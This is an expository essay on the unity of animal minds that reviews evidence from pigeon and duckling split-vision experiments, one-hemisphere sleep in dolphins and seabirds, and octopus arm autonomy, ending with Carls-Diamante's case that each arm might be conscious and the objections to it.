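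Jiménez Ortega, Stoppa and colleagues (2008), in *Limits of intraocular and interocular transfer in pigeons*, tested the yellow fields of freely walking pigeons. Each bird walked back and forth between two feeders and pecked a left or right key, depending on which of two shapes appeared on a screen to one side. The researchers then showed the shapes on the other side as well, without rewarding any answer, so the birds could not learn from the test. Eight birds averaged 85% correct on the trained side and 56% on the new side, where guessing would have given 50%. One pigeon got every answer right on the new side, and nobody could find out why. The other seven were still near chance after 800 rewarded trials there, and two of them had not learned the task after 5,760 trials over 72 days.

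The same birds showed a similar failure within one side of the brain, which weakens this evidence for two minds. They had first learned the task with the screen in front of them, and the researchers had moved it to the side in small steps. At about 45 degrees, where the shapes left the red field and entered the yellow field of the same eye, accuracy fell to 58%, and the birds needed about twice as much training as at earlier positions. The two fields feed largely separate pathways in the brain. If failing to transfer a lesson showed that there were two minds, a pigeon would have one for the front of each eye's view and another for the side. A more reasonable conclusion is that what a pigeon learns can stay tied to the pathway through which it learned it.

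Ducklings show the same separation in *imprinting*, the process by which a newly hatched duckling learns to follow its mother. A duckling will also imprint on a moving decoy. Scientific American reports that Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik of Oxford covered one eye of each of 64 ducklings and let them follow a red or a blue decoy. According to Neuroscience News' *Ducklings Maintain Two Separate Memory Banks of Visual Information*, ducklings tested with the same eye, or with both, preferred the decoy they knew. Those tested with the other eye followed either decoy, and this lasted at least three hours.

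In a second experiment, ducklings learned to follow one decoy with the left eye and another with the right. With one eye open, they weakly favoured the decoy they had followed with that eye. With both open, they had no preference, and the report suggests that the two memories may have cancelled each other out. But ducklings that had met both decoys with both eyes open were also close to indifferent. So the ducklings may have had no preference simply because they knew both decoys, whichever eye they had learned with.

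Martinho points out that birds with eyes on the sides of their heads often see an object with only one eye, so the two halves of a wild bird's brain may commonly hold different information. Kacelnik goes further and suggests that the unified visual mind may be a mammalian innovation. The experiments support Martinho's claim better than Kacelnik's, because a person can have two memories that stay unconnected for three hours and still be one person.

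A bird may also know more than it shows. Stevens and Kirsch (1980), in *Interocular transfer in pigeons of color discrimination but not motor response training*, taught pigeons with one eye covered to peck a key for grain. When they covered the other eye instead, the birds did not peck at all. But the birds' colour learning did transfer once they had also learned to peck with the second eye open. The first test alone would have wrongly suggested that the second hemisphere had learned nothing.

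Xiao and Güntürkün (2009), in *Natural split-brain?*, trained eight pigeons with both eyes open to watch a pattern of stripes and peck one of three keys to show whether it was moving up, moving down or standing still. The birds needed 71 sessions on average to become reliable, and then had ten practice sessions with each eye alone. By the end of this practice, they scored 87.5% with both eyes, 54% with the right eye and 39.6% with the left. Guessing would have given about 33%. In later tests with only the left eye open, they nearly always pecked the left key, whatever the stripes did. Poor sight is an unlikely explanation, because pigeons can solve harder visual problems with the left eye. Xiao and Güntürkün infer that only the left hemisphere, which serves the right eye, had stored the rules.

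This result fits the two-subject view less well than it seems. If a pigeon contained two subjects, both would have watched the same lessons for months, yet only one would have learned what to do. A division of labour within one mind explains this more simply. A defender of the two-subject view could reply that one subject did the work while the other went along, much as a passenger may never learn the route.

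### The fibres that cross

In 2015 Letzner, Simon and Güntürkün traced the pigeon's anterior commissure, a bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres, cell by cell. In mammals, the fibres between the hemispheres mostly join matching areas and run in both directions. In pigeons, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Are birds “natural split-brains”?* (2015), most of them run one way, to areas that do not match, and come from a rather small cluster of cells. Most areas of the upper brain send nothing across by this route. The university concludes that the phrase "natural split-brains" is wrong for the areas that communicate through the commissure, but accurate in that so few cells take part.

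These cells still affect what a bird does. When the hemispheres favour different responses, one often takes charge, which researchers call *meta-control*. In an experiment reported by Ruhr University Bochum, its biologists and colleagues in Beijing taught each hemisphere of a pigeon to peck a different colour pattern. They then gave the bird choices that called for a different response from each hemisphere, before and after cutting the anterior commissure. The cut seemed to change how control was divided. The hemispheres evidently influence each other inside the brain before the bird acts, but that doesn't settle whether they share one mind, since two people struggling over a steering wheel also influence each other.

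An experiment with colours gives better evidence that a bird's hemispheres can combine what they have learned. Scientific American's *Pirate-Eye Pigeons Reveal How the Brain Talks to Itself* describes pigeons in which one hemisphere had learned that blue was a better choice than green, and the other that green was better than yellow. The pigeons then saw blue and yellow together for the first time, with both eyes open. Birds raised in the light chose blue, but those raised in the dark did not know which to choose. They could still judge the familiar pairs with either eye.

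Choosing blue takes both pieces of information, so the light-raised birds were access-unified in this task. Split-brain patients usually cannot combine KEY and RING like this, so on this test, at least, these pigeons are less divided than a person after surgery. The dark-raised birds make it hard to count minds by how well the hemispheres cooperate, because pigeons of the same species, with the same kinds of connecting fibres, would then have one mind or two depending on the light they were raised in.

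### Sleeping with half a brain

Dolphins have a corpus callosum, but their hemispheres seldom sleep deeply at the same time. *Cetacean sleep* (Lyamin, Manger and colleagues, 2008) reviews recordings of electrical activity from the brains of dolphins, porpoises and whales. In a bottlenose dolphin, each hemisphere spends about four hours a day in slow-wave sleep, the kind with large, slow waves of activity. In six bottlenose dolphins, episodes of sleep in one hemisphere lasted 42 minutes on average, and the longest lasted more than two hours. Sleep in one hemisphere at a time made up 70 to 90% of the total across the species studied. Dolphins can swim and come up to breathe while one hemisphere sleeps. Each side of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, falls asleep along with the hemisphere above it.

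People had long assumed that birds sleep this way in flight, but nobody had recorded it. For *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight* (2016), Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues attached recorders to great frigatebirds, large seabirds that cannot rest on the water, during flights of up to ten days over the Pacific. The birds slept about 41 minutes a day in the air, less than a tenth of what they slept on land, in episodes of about eleven seconds. About 72% of their slow-wave sleep in flight was deeper in one hemisphere than the other, compared with 48% on land. In roughly half of this uneven sleep, the difference was large enough for the researchers to count only one hemisphere as asleep.

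Frigatebirds seem to use the waking side of the brain to watch where they are going. When the left hemisphere slept more deeply, they circled left 65% of the time and right 9% of the time. The waking right hemisphere gets its signals from the left eye, so the open eye probably faced into the turn. Ducks on land similarly point the open eye towards a possible threat.

Birch and colleagues call sleep in one hemisphere suggestive of more than one stream of consciousness, but not conclusive. It would be odd to say that a dolphin in this state has half a mind, since its waking hemisphere sees and guides its swimming, and people with a single working hemisphere are whole subjects even though they have lost some abilities. The only serious dispute is about what the sleeping hemisphere was doing before it fell asleep. Perhaps it belonged to a second subject, which is now resting and will soon wake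 and take over. Or perhaps there has been one subject all along, which can perceive and do less while part of its brain sleeps.

The recordings cannot show which of these views is right. If deep sleep brings no experience, each view implies that one subject is having experiences while half the brain sleeps. Even if different subjects took turns having experiences, that would not support the multitudes view. The answer depends on how the hemispheres work together when both are awake, and the dolphin's intact corpus callosum gives some reason to expect that they share information.

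Lyamin and colleagues report that fur seals sleep mostly with both hemispheres on land and much more one-sidedly in the water. The seal's brain has the same connections in both places, so it seems unlikely that the seal gains a second subject when it enters the water. More likely, it changes how it sleeps because it has to keep moving and breathing.

### Reasoning from patients to animals and back

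Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2021 studying these animals and the human patients together. He argues that many vertebrates approximate the split-brain condition to various degrees, because the upper parts of the two sides of their brains have little connection to each other. In humans, the condition appears to produce two minds in one body, at least in some circumstances, so we should ask whether it does in these animals too. Neither animal experience nor the effects of the surgery is well understood, and he thinks that studying them together might help us understand both.

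If Schechter is right that a patient like TJ has two subjects, anyone who thinks a pigeon is one subject has to explain what the pigeon has that TJ lacks. The colour experiment supplies part of an answer, since light-raised pigeons could combine what their hemispheres had learned. But in the yellow-field experiments, pigeons failed much as TJ did when she had to report with one hand where somebody had touched the other.

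Suppose instead that we are sure a pigeon is one subject. Something other than a corpus callosum must then unify it, such as the brainstem, the smaller nerve bundles or the bird's own movements. Split-brain patients still have a brainstem and still move about, so our confidence about the pigeon would count in favour of their having one mind, at least in ordinary life. But that confidence may rest only on our habit of counting animals by counting bodies, in which case it is not evidence about how many subjects a body contains.

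Development also limits the comparison. A patient's brain developed with a corpus callosum and then lost it, while a bird's brain developed without one and may have come to use its smaller bundles more fully. Sperry mentions early clinical reports that people born without a corpus callosum had no consistent symptoms. Those reports are weak evidence by themselves, because doctors of the time also missed the effects of the surgery. But they raise the possibility that a brain that never had a corpus callosum is less divided than one that has lost it.

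### One body and one brainstem

The simplest argument that a bird is one subject is that it behaves like one. It flies, lands and feeds without its two sides interfering with each other. Martinho finds it "somewhat baffling" that a flying bird could manage this with two separate banks of information competing for control. It is less baffling given that the frigatebirds sometimes kept soaring while both hemispheres slept. Lower parts of the nervous system can evidently keep a gliding bird in the air, so smooth flight is poor evidence either that the hemispheres form one mind or that two minds are cooperating.

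A better argument is that the two hemispheres share a brainstem. Sperry observed that in split-brain patients, an emotion aroused in one hemisphere quickly reaches the other, presumably through the brainstem, and that some aspects of attention and alertness reach both. For this reason, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and others thought the patient's conscious self might remain whole. Sperry still thought there were two minds, because each hemisphere was unaware of what the other perceived and thought.

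Recent work on sleeping lizards suggests that lower parts of the brain can coordinate its two sides as well as spread a mood. *Competition between brain hemispheres during sleep*, from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, describes recordings from the same area on both sides of the brain in the bearded dragon (*Pogona*). In slow-wave sleep the two sides worked independently. In REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly, they were synchronized, with one side leading the other by 20 milliseconds. The lead changed sides about once per sleep cycle. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the signals responsible pass through circuits where the midbrain meets the hindbrain, rather than directly between the two areas. All vertebrates have these circuits, which contribute to visual attention in birds.

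So a brain without a corpus callosum can coordinate its two sides to within a fiftieth of a second. But the researchers say the two sides compete, and the more active one usually leads. A circuit like this would fit Bayne's switch model, because it could pass a single consciousness from one side to the other. It would also fit a brain with two subjects that had to avoid giving one body contradictory orders. The lizards were asleep, so the finding is weak evidence of how the sides work together when the animal is looking for food.

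Those who think a bird is a single subject can also appeal to its movements. A pigeon keeps turning its head and walking about, so one eye often sees what the other saw a moment earlier. Downey made this argument for human patients, and it may apply better to birds, which have never had a corpus callosum to rely on. It could also explain the failures of transfer between the eyes in the laboratory, where an eyepatch or the position of a screen stops the second eye from seeing what the first saw. One of the pigeons that Jiménez Ortega and colleagues trained did well on the new side only in sessions when it turned its head towards the screen.

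This constant feedback would give a bird's hemispheres much the same information. That alone would not give them a single experience, since two people who watch the same football match still have separate experiences. The pigeons that chose blue over yellow are harder to explain this way, because neither eye had seen the two colours together before. The birds could not have copied the answer from one side to the other by moving their heads. They had to combine two lessons inside the brain, which is better evidence for a single subject than the fact that both hemispheres are in the same body.

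## How much can an octopus arm do without the brain?

Split-brain patients and birds might have two minds because they have two similar hemispheres with little connecting them. The case for several minds in an octopus rests on its arms, which contain most of its neurons and can keep gripping and recoiling for hours after being cut off. Some writers say an octopus has nine brains. Whether that description is fair depends on how much the arms can do without the brain's help.

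### Counting neurons and fibres

According to Olson (2025), in *Sensorimotor Circuits for the Control of the Flexible Octopus Arm*, the common octopus has about 40 million neurons in its central brain, 130 million in the two optic lobes beside it, which process vision, and 350 million in its arms. The arms hold about two-thirds of these 520 million neurons. Each arm has some 44 million, roughly as many as the central brain.

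Olson takes these numbers from the anatomist J. Z. Young, who published them in 1963 and 1971. Newer papers give slightly different figures. Carls-Diamante gives 45 to 50 million for the brain and 120 to 180 million for the optic lobes. Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025), in *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, put about 330 million of 500 million neurons outside the central nervous system. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* gives about 200 million cells for the adult brain and optic lobes together, somewhat more than Young's 170 million. These differences don't change the overall picture, but many modern figures derive from Young's, so their agreement does little to confirm his numbers.

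Carls-Diamante's figure of 30,000 nerve fibres connecting the brain, optic lobes and arms is misleading. Sivitilli, Smith and Gire (2022), in *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, estimate that 32,000 fibres carry signals from the brain to the arms and 140,000 carry signals back. The 30,000 figure is therefore about right for the outgoing fibres alone, but the total is more than five times as large.

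Even so, relatively few nerve fibres connect the arms to the brain. The suckers contain about 18 million sensory neurons, nearly 130 for every fibre that enters the brain. About 3 million motor neurons work the muscles of the arms and suckers, more than 90 for every fibre that leaves the brain. The brain therefore can't receive everything the suckers detect or control each muscle separately.

Having few fibres between the brain and the arms need not divide an octopus's mind. Sperry's animals could still compare things across the midline when the surgeon had left only a thin strand of fibres between the hemispheres. An octopus probably has fewer fibres than that strand did, and they do a different job, connecting a brain to limbs rather than one hemisphere to the other. With so few fibres, the arms must do a lot of processing, but we can't tell from the count how well the results reach the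 brain.

### Inside an arm

An *axial nerve cord* runs down the middle of each arm, above a double row of 200 to 300 suckers. It weaves from side to side and swells over each sucker. Every sucker also has its own *ganglion*, a small cluster of nerve cells, and four thinner cords run through the arm's muscle. At the base of the arm, the axial cord's nerve cells end and the cord continues to the brain as a bundle of fibres.

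After the 1960s, nobody studied this system closely until recently. In 2025 Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale reported in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* that the cord is segmented. In the California two-spot octopus, its nerve cells form columns separated by thin, collagen-rich walls, with about seven and a half columns for each sucker all the way down the arm. The nerves leave the cord through these walls. Those going to a sucker spread around it in order, so the cord contains a map of each sucker. Those going to the arm muscles take different routes from one wall to the next, so several neighbouring segments have to act together to work a whole slice of the arm.

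Squid have segments in their arms and in the sucker-covered ends of their tentacles, but the bare tentacle stalks have no clear ones. The segments are therefore probably involved in controlling suckers.

Segments explain how an arm might control one place, but not how it coordinates places far apart. In *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, Olson and Ragsdale (2026) injected dyes into the cord to trace the fibres that run along it. They found that the thick bundle already known to connect the arm to the brain has four main parts and seems also to carry fibres that begin and end within the arm. They also found long tracts deeper in the cord, some nearer the suckers and others nearer the arm muscles. These would let suckers and muscles some distance apart influence each other without signals going through the brain. The researchers didn't record what passes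 along the fibres, so this is still an inference from anatomy.

### One reach from start to finish

When an octopus sees a crab and reaches for it, signals from the eye go through the optic lobe to the *basal lobes*, the brain's highest centres for movement, and from there through lower centres to the arm. Octopuses usually reach with whichever arm lies in the line between the eye and the target.

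The brain seems to set only a few things, including the arm's direction, both vertical and horizontal, and the strength of the movement. Gutfreund, Flash and Fiorito recorded electrical activity in the muscles during reaches and found that its level at the start predicted the arm's top speed near the end. A command given at the start may therefore be enough to set the speed of the whole movement.

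Circuits in the arm carry out the rest of the movement. A bend forms, usually near the base, and travels towards the tip as a wave of muscle contraction straightens the arm behind it. *Organization of octopus arm movements* (1996) reports that the bend always speeds up and slows down in the same pattern, once its speed and distance are accounted for. The pattern also appeared when octopuses extended an arm without a target, and when two arms reached together, their movements matched. An octopus arm has no joints and can bend anywhere, so planning the position of every part would take an enormous amount of calculation, most of which the travelling bend makes unnecessary.

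The arm then adjusts its movement to what it feels. If it has to go through a narrow opening, the bend may begin halfway along. When a sucker touches food, it grips, and the neighbouring suckers turn towards the same spot. To bring the food to the mouth, the arm produces two waves of muscle activity, one starting at its base and the other where the suckers are holding the food. The arm bends where the waves meet, forming a temporary elbow. This puts the elbow in a suitable place for each catch, without the brain needing information about how far along the arm the food is.

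*Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris* suggests that a general command from the brain and local sensation together determine where along the arm a movement starts, so the arm does not reach entirely on its own.

### Arms cut off from the brain

The classic evidence for independent arms comes from Rowell's experiments on arms he had removed from octopuses, which Carls-Diamante describes. Suckers on a severed arm gripped whatever touched them for up to three hours, and more strongly than they usually do on a living animal. When Rowell pricked an arm with a needle, the skin flinched and the whole arm drew back. The arm also flexed and pushed out its suckers in a way that would make them touch the needle.

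In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Pathways in the Arm of Octopus* (1963), Rowell found that cutting the nerves from the axial cord abolished the suckers' reflexes, and he traced the control of single suckers to the ganglia in the cord.

Key and Brown (2018) recount in *Designing Brains for Pain* that a severed arm will accept a piece of sardine but reject one soaked in quinine, which is intensely bitter. A chemical reflex would be enough to produce this behavior, even though it looks like a choice.

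The same experiments showed that the brain can stop an arm from rejecting objects, which the arm does easily by itself. Octopuses that had lost the upper part of the brain but kept the lower part could no longer reject objects. They could still do so if the surgeon spared a group of lobes called the *inferior frontal system*. So the lower brain appears to hold back the arm's rejection reflex, and the inferior frontal system appears to release it. The strong grip of Rowell's severed arms fits this account, because they had no brain to restrain them.

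Disconnected arms can also make whole reaches, which are more complex than grasping or recoiling. In 2001, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues touched disconnected arms or stimulated them electrically, and the arms extended almost exactly as they do in a living octopus (*Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*). This is strong evidence that the instructions for a reach are in the arm. It is much weaker evidence that the arm has any purpose in reaching, because the experimenters started each movement and the arm was not aiming at anything.

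A more recent experiment recorded activity in the nerve cord just before such a movement. For *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues (2025) took arms from seven octopuses, put 16 fine electrodes into the cord, and squeezed or shocked the arm at one of three places. The number of nerve impulses in the first tenth of a second helped to predict the arm's response. The team's models could tell with about 89% confidence whether the arm would move, and with about 75% confidence whether it would swing sideways or curl. Since the cord's early activity is related to the kind of movement that follows, the cord does more than pass on a signal to move.

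Some arm responses probably need the brain. In *Neural responses to light stimulation in the octopus arm*, Chang and Hale (2025) found that light on an arm, especially blue light, triggers activity that travels along the arm's nerve cord. The arm tips pull away from light even when the octopus isn't using its eyes. But Sivitilli and colleagues think this withdrawal probably depends on the brain, so an arm without the brain may detect light but be unable to avoid it.

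### A brain without a map of the body

The strip of human cortex that controls movement contains a rough map of the body, running from the toes to the tongue. In 2009 Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues, in *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, looked for a similar map in the octopus by stimulating the basal lobes electrically. They could not make any one arm move by itself. Stimulation moved several arms in the same way, and stimulating different places could produce the same movement. Carls-Diamante infers that the higher centres represent kinds of action rather than parts of the body, and that the brain may distinguish the arms poorly or not at all.

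The second inference goes further than the experiment supports. Olson describes earlier work in which stimulating the *brachial lobe*, lower in the brain, made a single arm contract if the electrode was close to where that arm's nerve entered. The brain therefore has a separate connection to each arm, even if the basal lobes contain no map of them. An octopus that reaches with the arm nearest its line of sight must also select that arm somehow. Electrodes are a crude way to look for such selection, since a current that excites many neurons together may not resemble any signal the brain normally sends.

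### Steering one arm through a maze

In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues ran a better test by seeing whether an octopus could learn to steer a single arm. The octopus put one arm into a maze with three possible routes and could see a mark showing which compartment was correct. Octopuses learned to guide the arm there. Visual information reaches the arm only through the brain, so the brain must have been directing the arm to a particular place. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain issues a general order and leaves the arm to find its own way.

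In 2020 the team tested octopuses without visual cues. Lab News' *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?* describes Y-shaped tubes with food at the end of both branches and a net blocking the food on the wrong side. Because both branches held food, the octopus could not choose by taste or smell and had to learn whether to send its arm left or right. The octopuses came to prefer the rewarded side. Gutnick's team concluded that the arms and the brain are more closely connected than the idea of a nine-brained animal suggests.

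Someone might object that the second maze trained the arm and not the brain, because an arm that found food after turning left might become more likely to turn left. Carls-Diamante does report a proposal that an arm's ganglia can store information for minutes, and perhaps for an hour, about what the suckers have done.

Older experiments on touch make this explanation less likely. Key and Brown describe octopuses that learned to tell two textures apart with one arm after researchers had cut their optic nerves. They got a piece of sardine for choosing one texture and a mild electric shock for choosing the other. Removing the whole upper brain abolished this learning, but sparing only the inferior frontal system preserved it, even though the animals could no longer walk or swim. If an arm could learn this by itself, destroying the upper brain should not have mattered so much. But the texture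 task differs from the maze, and a direct answer would require testing whether an octopus trained with one arm can do the maze with another.

The brain also seems not to learn some things from the arms. Octopuses failed to learn to tell objects apart by weight, and they could not distinguish a texture from the same texture at a different angle. Both tasks would be easy for an animal that knew exactly how its limbs were bent and how hard its muscles were working. Sivitilli and colleagues conclude that little of this information reaches the brain, but they accept that the 2020 maze experiment shows the brain has some control over the direction of an arm the octopus cannot see. Olson notes that researchers still disagree about how much octopuses depend on a sense of where their arms are.

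### How the arms work together

An octopus's suckers grip almost anything, but its arms don't get stuck to one another. In 2014 Nesher and colleagues discovered that a chemical in octopus skin stops the suckers from attaching to it, and Sivitilli and colleagues report that this still works in a severed arm. The brain can apparently override the effect, because living octopuses sometimes grab a severed arm. The chemical keeps the arms from seizing each other without the brain's help, so the octopus doesn't need to keep track of where they all are.

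The arms can also influence one another directly. The nerve ring at their bases has two bundles of fibres, one connecting each arm to its nearest neighbours and one connecting it to the rest. If an experimenter stimulates one arm, the nearest arm turns towards the stimulated spot, even when neither is connected to the brain. When an arm's link to the ring is cut, the arm coordinates less well with the others as the animal crawls. In 2022 biologists found another route between the arms. Neuroscience News' *Unique Features of Octopus Create an Entirely New Way* reports that some of the thin nerve cords in the muscles run between arms on opposite sides of the body.

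Gendreau and colleagues studied this cooperation by giving 14 octopuses an opaque dome, made to look like rock, with one of five items hidden inside. The animals had to feel for the item through openings in the dome. In 117 trials, the team recorded 394 cases in which an octopus touched the item with one arm and then brought in another. In 44% of these, it used a neighbouring arm. Two of the seven other arms are neighbours, so choosing at random would have given about 29%.

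We would expect the preference for neighbours if the nerve ring passed the message from arm to arm. But more than half the time the octopus used an arm farther away, often one near an opening. This flexibility might come from the brain, from the other connections between the arms, or just from the shape of the dome. Octopuses typically had three to five arms inside at once and held on to the outside with the others. Over a whole trial, they explored with all eight about equally.

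Crawling gives clearer evidence of central control. Each arm pushes rhythmically, but the arms do not follow one another in any fixed order, and an octopus can change direction without turning its body. Researchers have suggested that the brain chooses which arms push from moment to moment. Stimulating part of the brain's basal lobes makes an octopus walk. Without them, the animal lies in a heap before crawling with movements of its suckers.

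### What "partly autonomous" can fairly mean

A severed octopus arm pulls away from a needle, and people have the same sort of reflex. As Scientific American's *Even Severed Octopus Arms Have Smart Moves* points out, the spinal cord makes you jerk your hand off a hot kettle. In other mammals, spinal circuits can also produce walking movements without input from the brain. An octopus researcher told Our Narratives that a mouse's disconnected spinal cord can control locomotion, and that an octopus essentially has eight spinal cords, one in each arm.

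Fouke and Rhodes observe that the axial cord in an octopus's arm is more like a spinal cord than a nerve, because it has extensive circuitry of its own, while the nerves in our limbs contain only fibres. Like a spinal cord, it also contains long tracts to and from the brain and other tracts that connect one part of the cord to another.

Some differences between the octopus's arm cords and our spinal cord make the arm look more independent. Sensory and motor neurons occupy different areas in our spinal cord but are mixed together in the octopus's cords. Primates have fibres that run straight from the cortex to the motor neurons that move the fingers, which gives the brain very fine control. The fibres from an octopus's brain seem to make broad contact with large groups of motor neurons along the arm. The octopus's eight cords together also have more neurons than its central brain and optic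 lobes combined, whereas no vertebrate's spinal cord has more neurons than its brain.

"Partly autonomous" therefore fairly describes how an arm carries out a movement. After a command or a touch, the arm can work out the details of the movement and complete it without further help from the brain. It may also start some movements without a command. Severed arms probe and grip so readily that Sivitilli and colleagues are tempted to regard exploring as an arm's default behavior when the brain isn't using it for something else. But probing nearby objects is not the same as having a plan, and the brain seems to be involved in the known cases where an octopus learns where to send an arm or which objects to refuse.

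The comparison with a spinal cord shows that reflexes and well-formed movements are not enough to establish a second mind, since few people think their own spinal cord has one. But it does not show that an octopus arm feels nothing, because we have little idea what a spinal cord with 44 million neurons and hundreds of tasting suckers could do. We are also confident that the human spinal cord is unconscious largely because people with spinal injuries can tell us what they no longer feel, and neither an octopus nor its arm can give us such a report.

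## Could an octopus arm have experiences of its own?

Nineteenth-century physiologists had a similar dispute about frogs. A frog can live for a while without its brain, and in 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger argued that such a frog is still conscious because its spinal cord can produce consciousness on its own.

### Pflüger's frog

Klein's *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (2016) describes how physiologists repeated Pflüger's best-known experiment. The experimenter hangs a brainless frog from a hook, touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and watches which foot wipes the acid off. The experimenter then rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog usually wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against any surface it can reach.

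Marshall Hall and others had explained the first wipe as a reflex, in which a signal enters the spinal cord and comes straight back out to the muscles. Pflüger thought this could not explain the change of foot. The frog seemed to be trying to get the acid off, and to choose a new way when the old one failed. If choice is a sign of consciousness, the frog was conscious. Pflüger's view also implied that consciousness is divisible, since a piece of the nervous system could be conscious after being cut off from the brain.

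The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements before it lost its brain, and now went through them mechanically. He thought they looked purposeful only because they were complicated. But brainless frogs can also deal with situations they are unlikely to have met before. If an experimenter lays a frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes. A mechanical explanation doesn't require the frog to have practised this, though. A circuit that registers where both legs are could guide one to the other from a new position, whether or not the frog felt anything.

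Later experimenters worked out which behaviours depend on which parts of the brain. A frog cannot jump without its cerebellum, for example, but changing feet requires no brain at all. In 1871 William Rutherford reported that frogs still changed feet after he had cut the spinal cord below the brainstem.

Pflüger's main ally in Britain, the writer and physiologist George Henry Lewes, cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down its back. After the frog recovered, Lewes irritated its upper body, and it crawled away on its front legs, dragging its hind legs as if they were paralysed. When he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl off while the front legs lay still. If trying to escape is a sign of feeling, the frog's body contained two things that could feel.

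Lewes thought his opponents faced a dilemma. He expected headless animals to show any behaviour that his opponents accepted as a sign of consciousness in whole ones, so they had to say either that headless animals have feelings or that whole animals are unconscious machines. To make this argument work, he had to give up his earlier view that spontaneous action is a sign of will, because he came to accept that frogs lose it along with their cerebral hemispheres. Such frogs will not even feed themselves. Lewes then argued that nobody can draw a sharp line between spontaneous and prompted action. That may be true, but these frogs still differ from whole ones in a way that he had originally thought important.

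Klein concludes that experiments settled what the frogs could do, but not whether they felt anything, because both sides could accept every result. In 1890 the psychologist William James still considered the dispute a stalemate. Klein says it ended about a decade later because one side's assumptions led to more productive research. Productive research gives physiologists a good reason to adopt an assumption, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a spinal cord feels anything.

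### Carls-Diamante's argument

An octopus arm raises Pflüger's question again, because it too responds to injury and makes well-formed movements without the brain. Carls-Diamante (2017), in *The octopus and the unity of consciousness*, argued that octopus consciousness may not be unified. In 2019 she added an account of what makes part of an animal a cognitive system in its own right, and in 2022 she suggested that each arm may be conscious. Put together, her case runs as follows:

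1. A system is cognitive if its parts affect one another in ways that let it coordinate sensation with movement.
2. An octopus arm does this. It doesn't matter that the processing happens outside the brain, because we would call the same processing cognitive if it happened inside the head.
3. A cognitive system is independent, and not just a part of a larger one, if it can do its job alone and has clear anatomical boundaries. An octopus arm can grip and reach after amputation, so it is independent.
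4. The structure of an animal's consciousness follows the structure of its nervous system.
5. The octopus's nervous system consists of largely self-sufficient parts that communicate relatively little.
6. So an octopus's consciousness may not be unified, and each arm may support a field of experience of its own.

The idea that location doesn't matter comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who used it in 1998 to argue that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. The human visual cortex fails the test for independence. It has a definite place and a definite job, but it would stop processing visual information if a surgeon removed it, so it is only part of a larger system. Carls-Diamante acknowledges that she is assuming consciousness has the same structure as the nervous system, and she does not try to prove it.

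In her 2022 paper, Carls-Diamante says an arm's experience would probably be *primary consciousness*, a direct awareness of the world without any reflection on that awareness. It might include what the suckers touch and taste. She follows Peter Godfrey-Smith in using sensing and acting to mark the boundaries of a mind, and observes that an octopus arm is easier to mark off this way than half of a divided human brain. She also cites Frank Grasso's proposal that an arm may contain a map of itself. Each sucker touches an object at a slightly different place and time, so the pattern across the suckers contains information about both the object and the arm's own movement. The highest movement centres in the brain apparently have no such map.

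Carls-Diamante also offers a reason why arms might have evolved consciousness. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella has proposed that conscious states help to settle conflicts over the skeletal muscles, because a body can often do only one thing at a time. An octopus has no skeleton, but its arms must also avoid getting in one another's way. This argument gives only limited support to the idea that each arm is conscious. If consciousness settles conflicts between arms, we should expect it where signals from several arms meet, in the nerve ring or the brain. A single arm would need it only for conflicts among its own suckers and muscles.

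Carls-Diamante describes her paper as largely speculative and accepts the growing evidence that an intact octopus has a single field of experience. She suggests that the arms' fields may fuse with one another and then with the brain's, so that an arm has a separate field only when detached. She compares this with split-brain patients, whose division shows mainly in the laboratory. In 2019 she had already written that it is reasonable to suppose the brain's system absorbs the others in an intact octopus. If so, an intact octopus would not contain nine subjects, and the multitudes view would be false of it, even if a severed arm had experiences for an hour or two.

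### Processing without experience

Schechter could argue that each half of a split-brain patient is conscious because it closely resembles a person with one working hemisphere. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that this argument does not work for an octopus arm, because an arm does not duplicate anything we already know to be conscious.

They propose a *mind-first strategy* instead. A researcher would first decide which of an octopus's processes are mental and what makes two mental states belong to the same mind. She could then count the octopus's minds, and only afterwards ask whether each is conscious. Researchers can apply this method to any animal, but it requires a theory of what a mind is and a theory of consciousness, and philosophers disagree about both. Schechter's argument needs neither theory at that stage, because anything conscious must also have mental states.

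Carls-Diamante's account of cognition sets a low bar for having a mind. Gottlieb and Fischer worry that the term "cognitive system" may cover processing that is not a mental state, such as edge detection in early vision. The human spinal cord also coordinates sensation with movement, so on this account it too may be a cognitive system. If we accept that, as Pflüger presumably would have, it is much less striking that an octopus arm is one.

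Gottlieb and Fischer's objection to the test for independence is stronger. Much of the evidence that the arms are independent comes from severed arms. Inferring from this that an intact octopus has nine minds is like inferring that everyone has two minds because cutting the corpus callosum could give them two. A part's behavior in isolation shows what it can do, but the multitudes view is about what it does in a living animal.

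One could instead use Schechter's test, which is whether the states of the arm and the brain affect one another directly. In the maze experiments, octopuses used what they saw to steer a single arm, which suggests that they do. The website of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology quotes Gutnick, who led the experiments, describing an octopus with "one brain and eight very clever arms". The test may not give a clear answer, because direct influence can still be limited. For example, the brain may direct an arm to the left without access to most of what the arm's suckers are sensing.

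Even if each arm had a mind, it would not follow that each arm was conscious. Gottlieb and Fischer's main objection to Carls-Diamante's 2017 argument is that it uses the arms' autonomy twice, first to show that they are independent systems and then to show that they have independent experiences. Autonomy may support the first conclusion but not the second, because a system can process information by itself without being conscious of any of it.

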